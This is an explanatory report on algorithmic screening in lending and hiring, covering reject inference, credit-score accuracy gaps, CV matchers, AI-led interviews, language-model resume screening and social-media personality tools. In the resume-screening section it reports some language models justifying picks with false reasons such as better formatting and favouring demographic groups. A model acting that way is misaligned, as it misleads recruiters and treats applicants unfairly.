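A lender can try to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine methods on the random sample, and five did worse overall than ignoring rejected applicants. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the average share of bad loans if the lender accepts the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

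| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who are typical of all applicants | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Label a selected few | 81.7% | 22.1% |

The best method, designed by Kozodoi and colleagues, first removes the rejected applicants who look least like accepted ones, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and those who look most like accepted ones, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the cases where its predictions are most certain, marking more of them bad than good. The lender adds these cases to its data, refits the main model and repeats the process until accuracy stops improving.

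The gain is real but small, and Kozodoi and colleagues gained more by testing the model on rejected applicants as well as accepted ones. For each rejected applicant, they drew an outcome at random, using the default risk implied by an earlier score. They measured accuracy on both groups together and averaged the results over many draws. This cut the typical error in the AUC from 12 points to about one.

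Better testing could add up to an estimated 5.67 cents of profit per dollar lent, because it helps the lender choose how many applicants to accept. Better training added at most 2.07 cents. Both figures are based on assumed loan terms rather than Monedo's accounts. Both methods also require the lender to keep data on rejected applicants, which raises privacy concerns.

Blattner and Nelson instead looked at how rejected applicants repaid their other debts. About 91% of people refused a mortgage had some other credit product, such as a card or a car loan, and their credit files show whether they kept up the payments. The lender doesn't have to risk bad loans to get this data. But the data leaves out people with no other credit, and someone may pay a mortgage more reliably than a credit card.

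### Lending to find out

Lending to a random sample gives the most reliable answer, but it is expensive, mainly because the lender has to fund high-risk applicants whom it would normally refuse (Kozodoi et al., *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, 2019). The Chinese microlender that approved everyone in its sample lost about $109 per loan.

A lender can limit the cost by testing only people just below the cut-off. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a loan to someone with a 20% risk loses $24 on average, so 100 trial loans would cost about $2,400. At a 30% risk, they would cost $9,600. The lender would learn little about people far below the cut-off from the cheaper trial, but would learn whether the cut-off is in the right place. In an article published by Stanford's business school, Blattner suggests that banks experiment with lending to people with relatively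 low scores, and says that some financial technology companies already do.

Researchers can sometimes get similar evidence without an experiment. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and Blattner and Nelson found that banks lend more there just before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and this leads to three extra defaults, the borrowers who narrowly qualified have a default rate of about 30%.

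The actual rates for people refinancing a mortgage were much lower. Among those who only just qualified, an estimated 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of other borrowers defaulted. The averages were 5.5% for all minority borrowers and 4.2% for all other borrowers. A lender that sets its cut-off by the average default rate would therefore underestimate the risk of the next person it approves.

### Less accurate scores for minority and low-income applicants

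A credit score that works well overall can be less accurate for some groups. Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, on mortgage applications from 2009 to 2016, using the other debts of both approved and rejected applicants. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and took income estimates from the credit bureau. The AUC was 80.5% for minority applicants and 86.3% for others. It was 78.7% for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 86.8% for the rest.

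Lenders have to use a single model for everyone, which may fit the majority best, but Blattner and Nelson found that this did not explain the lower accuracy for minority applicants. In the best model they built, the AUC was 84.0% for minority applicants and 88.7% for others. Fitting a separate model to minority applicants gave an AUC of 83.9% for them, and giving them more weight in a shared model gave 84.0%.

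Differences in credit files explain more of the accuracy gap. VantageScore had an AUC of about 72% for people with one or two accounts and 85% for people with 10 to 14. It was also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted and for people who had never had a mortgage. Minority and low-income applicants were more likely to have these features in their files. Together, the features account for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants.

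Most of the remaining gap comes from people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict, but their evidence is only suggestive. They also tried adding records of payday loans, which often don't appear in ordinary credit files, but this didn't narrow the gap.

### How a calibrated score can still reject more good borrowers

A score is calibrated if its probabilities are right on average, so that 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% do default. A score that is calibrated for every group can still treat the groups differently, as the next table shows. Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay, and the cut-off is 16.7%.

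| | Group A, full files | Group B, thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, predicted risk 10% | 60 people, 6 default | 20 people, 2 default |
| Rejected | 40 people at 35% risk, 14 would default | 80 people at 22.5% risk, 18 would default |
| Would repay but rejected | 26 of 80 (33%) | 62 of 80 (78%) |

Every prediction in the table is right on average, and the two groups are equally creditworthy overall. But group A's files contain enough information to separate most of the safe borrowers from the risky ones. In group B, most safe borrowers look the same as risky ones, so they all get a middling score that doesn't meet the cut-off. The lender has no financial reason to lend to the people it rejects in group B, because it would lose an average of $42 on each loan.

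Poor information can also lead to fewer rejections. With a cut-off of 25%, the lender would accept everyone in group B but still only 60 people in group A. Thin files do the most harm when a lender is strict and the average applicant doesn't qualify.

Blattner and Nelson estimated the effect on real mortgage lending, where lenders approved 37.4% of minority applicants and 54.5% of others. They counted a rejection as wrongful if the lender would have approved the loan had it known the applicant's true risk. In their model of the market, the rate of wrongful rejections was 9.7% for minority applicants and 3.2% for others.

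They then simulated what would happen if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else. The approval rate for minority applicants rose to 45.4%, closing nearly half of the gap. In their abstract, they make a similar claim about disadvantaged groups in general, but the results for low-income applicants don't support it. The approval rate for that group rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%, and wrongful rejections rose from 6.2% to 8.6%. The main benefit was that lenders approved fewer people who were too risky.

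Relying on the credit score alone would lead to more wrongful rejections, especially of minority applicants. When Blattner and Nelson removed all other information from the simulation, such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 3.2% to 3.9% for others. Another option is to move the cut-off. *One threshold doesn't fit all*, by Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, studies different lending cut-offs for lower-income areas.

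### Better models or better data

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with both traditional statistical models and machine learning, which lenders often hope will find good borrowers whom older formulas miss. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between and within groups.

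A flexible model could cause this change in two ways. It can find more complicated links between, say, income, debt and default, or it can combine permitted inputs into a proxy for the borrower's race. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the first, which a ban on using race does little to prevent.

Blattner and Nelson's results look more favourable to machine learning. Their best model had an AUC about five points higher than a simple model's for both minority and other applicants, although it also used more of the credit file. The two findings are compatible, because a more accurate model can raise some borrowers' predicted risk while lowering others'. Suppose an old model puts two borrowers at 15% and a new one correctly puts them at 8% and 22%. With a cut-off of 16.7%, both get a loan under the old model, but only the first does under the new one. If the people whose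 predicted risk goes up are disproportionately Black or Hispanic, the approval gap can grow even though accuracy improves equally for both groups.

New data may help more than new models. Di Maggio and colleagues studied a large US online lending platform that considers education and employment as well as credit records. They compared its decisions with those of a "traditional model" that the platform used for regulatory reporting. They reported in their December 2022 draft that the traditional model was 70% more likely to reject an applicant, so if the platform refused 40 applicants, the traditional model would refuse 68.

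The published version of *Invisible Primes* gives a figure that looks more modest. The platform approves 15% to 30% of the applicants with low credit scores whom traditional models reject, and charges them less. Those who benefit most are "invisible primes", people with thin files and low scores who are unlikely to default. They gain mainly from the additional data, while a more sophisticated model helps more when the credit file is already fairly full.

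These results fit well with Blattner and Nelson's conclusion that the problem lies in the files. They have two weaknesses, though. The study used a reporting model in place of a real competing bank, which might have approved some of these people after looking at their payslips. One of the three researchers, Carmichael, also worked at Upstart, an online lending platform, and the paper doesn't name the platform it studied.

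*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, by Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, reports similar evidence from Mexico, where transactions on a delivery app predicted creditworthiness among people with no credit record. The published version of *Invisible Primes* finds that wider access to credit improved borrowers' later finances on average, though borrowers who defaulted may still have ended up worse off.

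## Building a filter for job applications

Lenders eventually find out whether a borrower repaid. Employers rarely get such a clear answer, because many jobs have no agreed measure of good work, and an employer can only measure the people it hired. Designers of hiring filters therefore tend to pick a target that is easier to record, such as whether a past applicant got a job offer, or use no target at all.

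### Fixed rules and CV matching

The simplest filter is a knock-out question, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence. Anyone who gives the wrong answer is rejected, however good the rest of the application is. Many applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store and track applications, can also check CVs against the requirements in the advert. These rules don't predict a target, such as job performance. The employer decides what is essential, and the software doesn't check whether people who meet the requirements do the job better. This hardly matters if the law requires a licence for the job, but a rule such as "five years' experience" also rejects an excellent applicant who has four and a half.

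A CV matcher gives a score instead of a yes or no. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial matcher that some of the world's largest companies use. The matcher extracts the applicant's qualifications, skills and experience, compares them with the job description and returns a score from 0 to 100. If the description asks for Python, for example, a CV that lists Python gets extra points.

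This score measures how closely a CV resembles the advert, so it leaves out people who describe the same skill in other words. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) cites a 2012 newspaper article suggesting that a filter might reject a statistician for writing "numeric modeler". Newer matchers probably handle synonyms better, but they still can't check whether the CV is true. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) examines applicants for a junior web development job who had completed an AI-led interview. About 21% of them had listed a required skill for which the AI then gave them the lowest possible rating. An expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements on whether a candidate had shown any proficiency.

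### Models trained on past hiring

A model can also learn from an employer's earlier decisions. The best-known example is Amazon's abandoned CV tool, which penalised CVs containing the word "women's".

A model can pick up such a rule without anyone intending it. Suppose an employer hired 100 of 1,000 male applicants and 5 of 100 female applicants. The word "women's" appears on 20 of the women's CVs, and the employer hired one of those 20. The hiring rate is 5% for CVs with the word and 9.6% for the others, so a model that predicts hiring will tend to give the word a negative weight. The weight is correct for predicting this employer's decisions, but those decisions don't show whether the rejected women would have done the job well.

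A model trained on past hiring decisions doesn't always copy their bias, though. Cowgill argues that the result depends on how consistently recruiters applied the bias. Suppose 100 graduates of famous universities and 100 other people apply for a job. If interviewed, 20% of the first group and 40% of the second would get an offer, but the recruiters prefer famous universities. If they interview 50 people from the first group and 10 from the second, they make 10 offers to the first and 4 to the second. A model that predicts offers will then rank the first group higher. If the recruiters are less consistent and interview 30 people from the second group instead of 10, that group gets 12 offers and the model will rank it higher.

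This requires reasonably fair interviews. If the interviewers also mark the second group down heavily enough, no amount of inconsistency among the recruiters will correct the model.

Some employers instead train a model on current staff, as pymetrics does with its games. That target is closer to actual work, but the training data leaves out everyone the employer rejected and usually those who left. If the employer has only hired one type of person for the job, the data contains no evidence that another type could do it.

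### Recorded and AI-led interviews

Some filters collect new information from applicants. On the interview platform that Avery and colleagues studied, applicants record answers of up to two minutes to five standard questions, such as how they once dealt with stress. Software transcribes the answers, and a model scores the text from 0 to 5 for qualities such as communication and adaptability. The model does not use the applicant's face or tone of voice. The vendor trained it on more than 125,000 interviews that two or three experts had rated, so it predicts how an expert would rate an answer. It does not measure how the person works, and applicants may score well because they are good at describing past projects, even if others did better work on theirs.

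In an AI-led interview, the software also asks follow-up questions. Aka and colleagues studied a tool made by the recruitment platform micro1. It interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task for technical jobs. A language model then rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

Interviews put some applicants off. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for US technology jobs to different procedures. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Only 40% completed a recorded interview, compared with 68% for a live online one, although that group had only 94 people. The gap was similar among the tenth with the best CV scores, of whom 92% clicked the link and 44% completed the recorded interview. In the experiments by Aka and colleagues, about 75% of the people invited to an AI-led interview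 didn't complete it.

### Do filters pick better workers?

Cowgill's field experiment comes closest to answering this question because it followed candidates after they were hired. A large company had trained a model on four years of applications for software engineering jobs to predict who would get an offer. The inputs included universities, former employers and how often each word appeared in the CV. Over about a year, the model scored roughly 40,000 new applications and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company automatically gave interviews to a random half of the 800 and left the other half, and everyone below 10%, to its human screeners. The interviewers didn't know how a candidate had been selected.

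Cowgill could therefore estimate outcomes for candidates the model picked but the screeners would have rejected. About 37% of them passed the interviews. According to the paper's abstract, they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates picked by both, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came from candidates whom recruiters tended to overlook, such as those with no referral, no work experience or a degree from a less prestigious university.

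The direction of the paper's results is more reliable than their size. Productivity was measured in lines of code added or deleted, which is crude, although colleagues reviewed the code and the company didn't reward length. The paper is also an unfinished draft with some results missing, and its main text gives the rise in acceptances as about 15% rather than 18%.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared two kinds of algorithm using a Fortune 500 company's records of applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs. According to MIT Sloan, the company received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months and rejected about 95% at the first screen. Both algorithms estimated an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The conventional one picked the people with the highest estimates. The other also explored, by favouring applicants whose estimates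 were uncertain.

Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 10% chance of doing well. The first resembles many people the company has interviewed, so the plausible range is only 8% to 12%. The second resembles very few, so her range is 2% to 18%. The exploring algorithm ranks people by the top of the range and picks the second applicant. If people like her do well, their estimate goes up. If they do badly, the range shrinks and the algorithm stops picking them.

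| Who chose the interviewees | Share of them hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms appear to have chosen far better than the recruiters, and the exploring algorithm's hiring rate was only a few points lower than the other's. But the analysis used past records, and the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues estimated how those people would have done from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. This method is reasonable if recruiters had little information beyond the CV, which was largely true here. It is less reliable for unusual applicants, because there are few similar people to compare them with, and the exploring algorithm is designed to pick such applicants.

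Two other checks supported the same conclusion. Among people the company interviewed, those who scored high on either algorithm were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences were almost unrelated to who was hired. Strict recruiters didn't pick better candidates than lenient ones, which suggests they weren't spotting qualities the algorithms missed. The company had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of hires, so the study gives better evidence about who gets hired than about who works well.

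### Trials of AI interviews

In the largest trial, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, and the AI agent belonged to the recruitment firm running the process, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

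*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, reports the main results for 53,660 applicants. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human, 18% more likely to start work and 18% more likely to stay at least a month. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 applicants got an offer after a human interview, 112 did after an AI interview. Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

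Job starts and one-month retention rose by the same proportion, so people who started after an AI interview were apparently about as likely to stay for a month as other starters. The AI interviews seem to have helped recruiters find more suitable workers, without making the average hire much better. Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to the consistency of the AI interviews, which varied less than the human ones while still adapting to each applicant. This consistency was associated with more information relevant to hiring.

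The AI saved less work than one might expect. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews and technical glitches disrupted about 7% of them.

Aka and colleagues tested whether an AI interview report helps recruiters choose candidates. Two of the four researchers work at micro1, which makes the tool. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed the AI interview, and recruiters saw the reports for a randomly chosen half of them. Hiring managers who knew nothing about the experiment then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. They passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted from CVs and CV scores alone. The difference was 17.5 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 34 points.

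The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for one job to a process with or without the AI interview. Pass rates differed by 20 points, but the range of uncertainty is about −3 to 43 points. Part of the difference may reflect motivation, because people who complete a 40-minute interview probably want the job more. Both experiments measured success in another interview and have no data on later work.

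In the field experiment by Avery and colleagues, published in March 2026, the platform's model and four professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. About a year after the applications, the researchers looked for the applicants on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them.

Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between the middle of the field and the top sixth) were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. The same difference was associated with a 3.9-point increase for the recruiters' scores and a 4.3-point increase for the CV matcher. The AI score also predicted who held a senior job title, which the recruiters' scores didn't.

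Avery and colleagues describe the AI as substantially better than the recruiters. The evidence for this is stronger for seniority than for new jobs, where it is fairly weak because the gap between the two scores could plausibly be due to chance. Even the AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. The evidence on new jobs may also be partly circular, since more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the platform and another employer's software may have helped some applicants get their new jobs by scoring them in the same way.

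The recruiters in the study seem to have formed an impression early and stuck to it, which may explain why they did worse. Their scores for the first answer were very similar to their scores for the other four (correlations above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the AI), and adding the later answers barely improved their predictions.

### Language models as CV readers

In the 2025 comparison by Anzenberg and colleagues, scoring CVs with a general-purpose language model cost between $0.80 and $21 per 1,000 applications. Such a model isn't trained to predict outcomes in the employer's records, so it avoids copying the employer's past mistakes, but it also doesn't use what the employer has learned about who does well.

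In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise a clearly better candidate. They took 186 real job adverts and had language models write a CV that met each advert's requirements. They then made a stronger version by adding one to three preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing one to three required ones. The stronger candidate therefore had every qualification the weaker one had, plus at least one more. Nine models compared the CVs in pairs and could abstain if neither was better.

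The table shows six of the models. The ranges cover CVs written by two different language models. The last column covers software engineering jobs and uses pairs of CVs that differed only in wording and in signs of race or sex.

| Model | Right choice, one qualification apart | Right choice, three apart | Abstained between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
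| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

An employer needs both kinds of test to interpret these results. Llama 3.3 70B did well on equal candidates largely because it abstained so often, including when one candidate was better. Llama 3.1 8B usually picked someone even when the candidates were equal. Models sometimes justified these picks with a false reason, such as better formatting. When Castleman and colleagues removed the option to abstain, some models also favoured certain demographic groups.

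For most models, over 90% of the errors on unequal pairs were abstentions, which do little harm if a recruiter then reads both CVs, but many real systems have to produce a ranking. Real candidates are also harder to compare, since one may have more experience and the other better qualifications. On anonymised real CVs from a Reddit forum, accuracy fell by an average of nine points. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger, newer ones generally did better, so current models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

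A model can also change its decision when only a CV's presentation changes. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each CV: the original, a wordier one, one in paragraphs instead of bullet points, one with AI-polished prose and one with the kind of damage software causes when it extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. Six small open models scored each CV separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores in pairs.

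Changing the presentation altered 28.5% to 45.6% of the pairwise results, depending on the model. The most accurate model ranked the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, but 29.6% of its results changed. These rates of change somewhat overstate reversals, because they also count changes from a tie to a preference, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading commercial systems. The study is a good reason to run the same test on a larger model before using it, but it doesn't show how often that model would fail.

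Many applicants now use language models to write their CVs, and a model may rate text it wrote more highly than other text. This would reward applicants who happen to use the same model as the employer. Chen and Xiao cite a 2025 paper on this self-preference, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* by Xu, Li and Jiang. Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini weren't necessarily more accurate on CVs they had generated themselves. The models could still have a self-preference, because it would show up when a model compares its own writing with someone else's, and the study measured accuracy separately for each writer's CVs.

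Specialised models may do better than general ones, but the main evidence comes from a vendor, Eightfold. Anzenberg and colleagues found a higher AUC for Eightfold's own match score than for any of the language models. At the median cut-off, though, Eightfold's model had an F1 score of 75.3%, against 74.9% for the best language model. The F1 score combines the share of recommended candidates who succeeded with the share of successful candidates whom the model recommended. An employer using that cut-off would have gained little accuracy from the specialised model, though it might gain more if it interviewed only the few highest-scoring candidates.

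### Wrongful rejections are hard to count

None of these studies measures how many good workers a filter rejects, because rejected applicants never do the job. Cowgill's experiment shows that human screeners turned away people who could pass the interviews. It can't show the same for the model, because the company didn't use the model to reject anyone. Applicants with low scores went to the human screeners, and those the screeners rejected never got an interview.

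An employer could find out by interviewing a random sample of the people its filter rejects, much as Monedo lent to a random sample of applicants. Suppose a filter rejects 2,000 people and the employer interviews 100 of them, without telling the interviewers that the filter rejected them. If 8 pass, about 160 of the 2,000 would have passed, with a plausible range of roughly 80 to 300. Few employers want to pay for 100 interviews that they expect to go badly. Even an employer that did would have to hire some of these people to see how well they do the job.

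A cheaper option is to track what happens to rejected applicants elsewhere. Lenders can look at how refused applicants repay their other debts, and the nearest equivalent for employers is LinkedIn. Aka and colleagues checked LinkedIn profiles five months after their second experiment. Of the people who completed the AI interview, 23% of those who passed and 21% of those who failed reported a new job. The small gap could mean that the AI failed many employable people. But a new job on LinkedIn doesn't show how hard it was to get or how well the person is doing in it, and someone who was wrong for a web development job may be good at another job.

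## Judging job applicants by their online profiles

Many employers read applicants' Facebook and X posts, most of which, unlike CVs, were not written for employers. They use online profiles to find candidates, check for posts they object to and infer an applicant's personality.

### What employers take from a profile

Recruiters can search LinkedIn for candidates by job title, skill or town, and software can rank the results. People with sparse profiles may never appear in such a search, and they won't know that they missed a job. Some vendors also compile profiles of people who do apply, and job seekers have sued Eightfold over this.

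Social media background checks cover posts, photos, videos, likes and shares on LinkedIn, X, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and other platforms, according to *Best Social Media Background Check* by Fama, which sells these checks. The employer chooses what they flag. Asurint's *Social Media Screening in Recruitment* lists options including threats, hate speech, sexual references, drug use and trolling.

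Other tools infer personality. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media*, describes products that analyse the language of public posts to predict traits such as teamwork, adaptability and leadership potential. According to the firm, these products are sold as a way to see a candidate's "real" personality and save the employer time.

The firm estimates that roughly 70% of employers screen social media profiles. Mönke, Roulin and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Social Media Assessments in Personnel Selection*, similarly report that about two in three recruiters do so. Employers who screen profiles don't necessarily check every applicant. In a 2013 survey that Acquisti and Fong (2016) cite in *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, 24% of hiring and personnel managers said they searched social media occasionally,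 8% frequently and 5% always. AI makes each search cheaper, so the share of applicants affected is probably rising. Hindustan Times' *AI Knows What You Did Online. Now Your Employer Does, Too* and Michelle's *Employers Are Using AI To Screen Job Seekers' Online Presence*, both news reports from July 2026, describe such a shift.

### Recruiters' ratings and later performance

In *Social Media for Selection* (2016), Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues tested whether recruiters can pick good workers from their Facebook profiles. They saved the profiles of 416 students at a US university who were looking for jobs or about to start one. Without seeing CVs, 86 recruiters then rated about five profiles each for general suitability and for ten qualities such as intelligence, integrity and work ethic. About a year later, the researchers began asking the students' supervisors at work for performance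 ratings, and obtained them for 142 students.

The recruiters' ratings didn't predict performance. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was −0.08 for suitability and −0.14 for the average of the ten qualities. The range of uncertainty for suitability was −0.25 to 0.09, so any positive relationship would be weak at most. The ratings didn't predict who would leave the job either, but only 4% of the students had left, too few for a good test.

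Supervisors gave nearly everyone high marks, which makes performance harder to predict, but other measures did predict it. Performance had a correlation of 0.23 with the students' scores on a college admission test and 0.31 with their scores on a short questionnaire about confidence in their own abilities.

The recruiters also disagreed with each other. When a second recruiter rated 90 of the profiles, the reliability of the pair's average suitability rating was only 0.23, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

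Women's suitability ratings were 0.35 standard deviations higher than men's. White students were rated higher than Black and Hispanic students by a similar margin, although the sample included only 29 Black students. Van Iddekinge and colleagues then looked at 36 profiles with very low ratings. Swearing appeared in 19, 17 showed the student drinking or at parties, and 13 (36%) belonged to students who were clearly non-White or had a traditionally non-White name. About 22% of all the students were non-White. An employer that relied on these ratings would have risked adverse impact without hiring better workers.

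More careful rating may not solve the problem. In *What's on job seekers' social media sites*, Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020) structured the assessments, for example by training the raters, and found no apparent improvement in predicting performance. That test had only 81 people, so it could have missed a modest gain. In another part of the research, which covered 140 Facebook pages, recruiters rated single applicants lower than those who were married or in a relationship, according to the University of Iowa (2021).

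An earlier study was more favourable. ERE reported that personality ratings made after a few minutes with a Facebook profile predicted job and academic performance better than a standard personality questionnaire. But the job-performance result came from only 56 people, as Van Iddekinge and colleagues note, and only two of the five ratings correlated with performance.

### Testing a personality tool for stability

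Software could in principle be more consistent than recruiters. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, checked this for two commercial tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, between November 2020 and September 2021. Both tools predict personality from a CV or a LinkedIn profile. The auditors had no access to the models and simply bought subscriptions for about $3,000. An employer or auditor could test a current product in much the same way:

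1. List the differences that the vendor treats as irrelevant, such as the file format of a CV.
2. Collect CVs, with consent, from people who resemble the job's applicants.
3. Make two versions of each CV that differ in only one of these ways.
4. Submit both versions at about the same time, and submit one of them again unchanged to see how much scores vary on their own.
5. Compare the scores.

Suppose five applicants get these scores for the same trait:

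| Applicant | PDF | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 66 |
| B | 62 | 40 |
| C | 55 | 58 |
| D | 41 | 45 |
| E | 30 | 28 |

B falls from second place to fourth, while C and D each move up one. The rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of people and S is the sum of the squared changes in rank. Here S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70. Rhea and colleagues required at least 0.90 and preferred 0.95, which are common standards for tests used to make decisions about individuals. An employer interviewing the top two would choose A and B from the PDFs but A and C from the text files.

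The auditor also needs to check whether one version gets higher scores in general. The rank correlation wouldn't show this because, like the AUC, it depends only on the order of the scores.

Rhea and colleagues ran these comparisons on the CVs and profiles of 94 graduate students. For each tool, the table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the traits that tool measures.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
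|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| CV or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn link added to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Same CV, a month later | No change | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal's score for "steadiness" roughly doubled for two people when they used a PDF instead of plain text, and roughly halved for two others. Humantic AI handled file formats well, but once it had processed a document containing an email address and a LinkedIn link, it gave the same personality scores to any later file with that address, even an otherwise blank page. In one case it connected a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

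The last row of the table is the weakest evidence, because people may have edited their profiles in the meantime. A vendor could also argue that a CV and a LinkedIn profile contain different information. But both tools let employers rank people scored from CVs against people scored from LinkedIn, which only makes sense if the source hardly matters. (The Humantic AI figures for that comparison come from just 27 people, whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn.)

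The participants were all computing and data science students, and the audit didn't test the "job fit" scores that the tools also offer. Both companies may have improved their models since 2021, so these results are a reason to test the current versions but don't show how well they work.

### What stability shows about validity

A tool can't measure personality well if its scores depend on the file format. A standard formula estimates how much unstable scores weaken a test's correlation with job performance. If a perfectly measured trait has a correlation of v with job performance, a test of that trait with reliability r has a correlation of v√r. For a trait with a v of 0.3, a test with a reliability of 0.95 would have a correlation of 0.29. With a reliability of 0.23, the lowest figure for Crystal when the source changed, the correlation would be only 0.14.

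A stable test can still be invalid. Software that scored applicants by surname length would pass every stability test but be useless. To show validity, a vendor has to compare its scores with a good measure of personality, and then with performance at work. Crystal advertised 80% accuracy and Humantic AI 80% to 100%, but neither gave enough detail for outsiders to check these figures. Both tools also report scores on DiSC, a four-trait personality model whose website doesn't recommend it for screening applicants.

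### Personality from a profile photo

Faces change slowly, so software that scores them can produce very stable results. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues used an algorithm that predicts five personality traits from a single photo. It gave MBA graduates similar scores from their LinkedIn photos and from student directory photos taken an average of about eight years earlier.

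The scores are much less impressive as a measure of personality. Other researchers had trained the algorithm on photos of people who filled in a personality questionnaire. In their validation sample, its predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in people's scores that the photo accounted for, about 2% to 13%.

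Guenzel and colleagues applied the algorithm to 96,909 graduates of US MBA programmes to see which combinations of traits went with higher pay. In the first job after the MBA, the 20% of men with the most favourable combinations earned 8.4% more than the 20% with the least favourable. For women the gap was 11.8%. Adjusting for race, attractiveness, age, business school and features of the photo reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. For comparison, the pay gap between White and Black graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women.

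The researchers didn't have actual salaries, so they used a data company's estimates, which were based on details such as job title, employer, location and seniority. The study therefore links the photo scores to the kinds of job people get, but provides little evidence about who earns more in the same job. It also didn't measure how well anyone worked. If employers prefer certain faces, an algorithm can predict careers by picking up that preference, just as a CV model can learn from biased hiring decisions. Adjusting for attractiveness only partly solves this problem.

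In the 2026 version, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues also report that people tend to enter occupations that value their predicted traits, and earn more when they do. The researchers don't recommend screening applicants this way. They acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, and they question whether it is ethical to reject someone for facial features that are hard to change. Gizmodo called the work "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull.

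### Do employers act on what they find?

Acquisti and Fong tested whether personal details on Facebook affect who gets an interview. In 2013 they sent 4,173 usable applications to US employers, one to each. The CVs presented the same man with the same qualifications, under names that testers didn't associate with any of the traits studied. Only his Facebook profile showed whether he was Muslim or Christian or, in the other half of the experiment, gay or straight. The application didn't link to the profile, so employers had to search for it.

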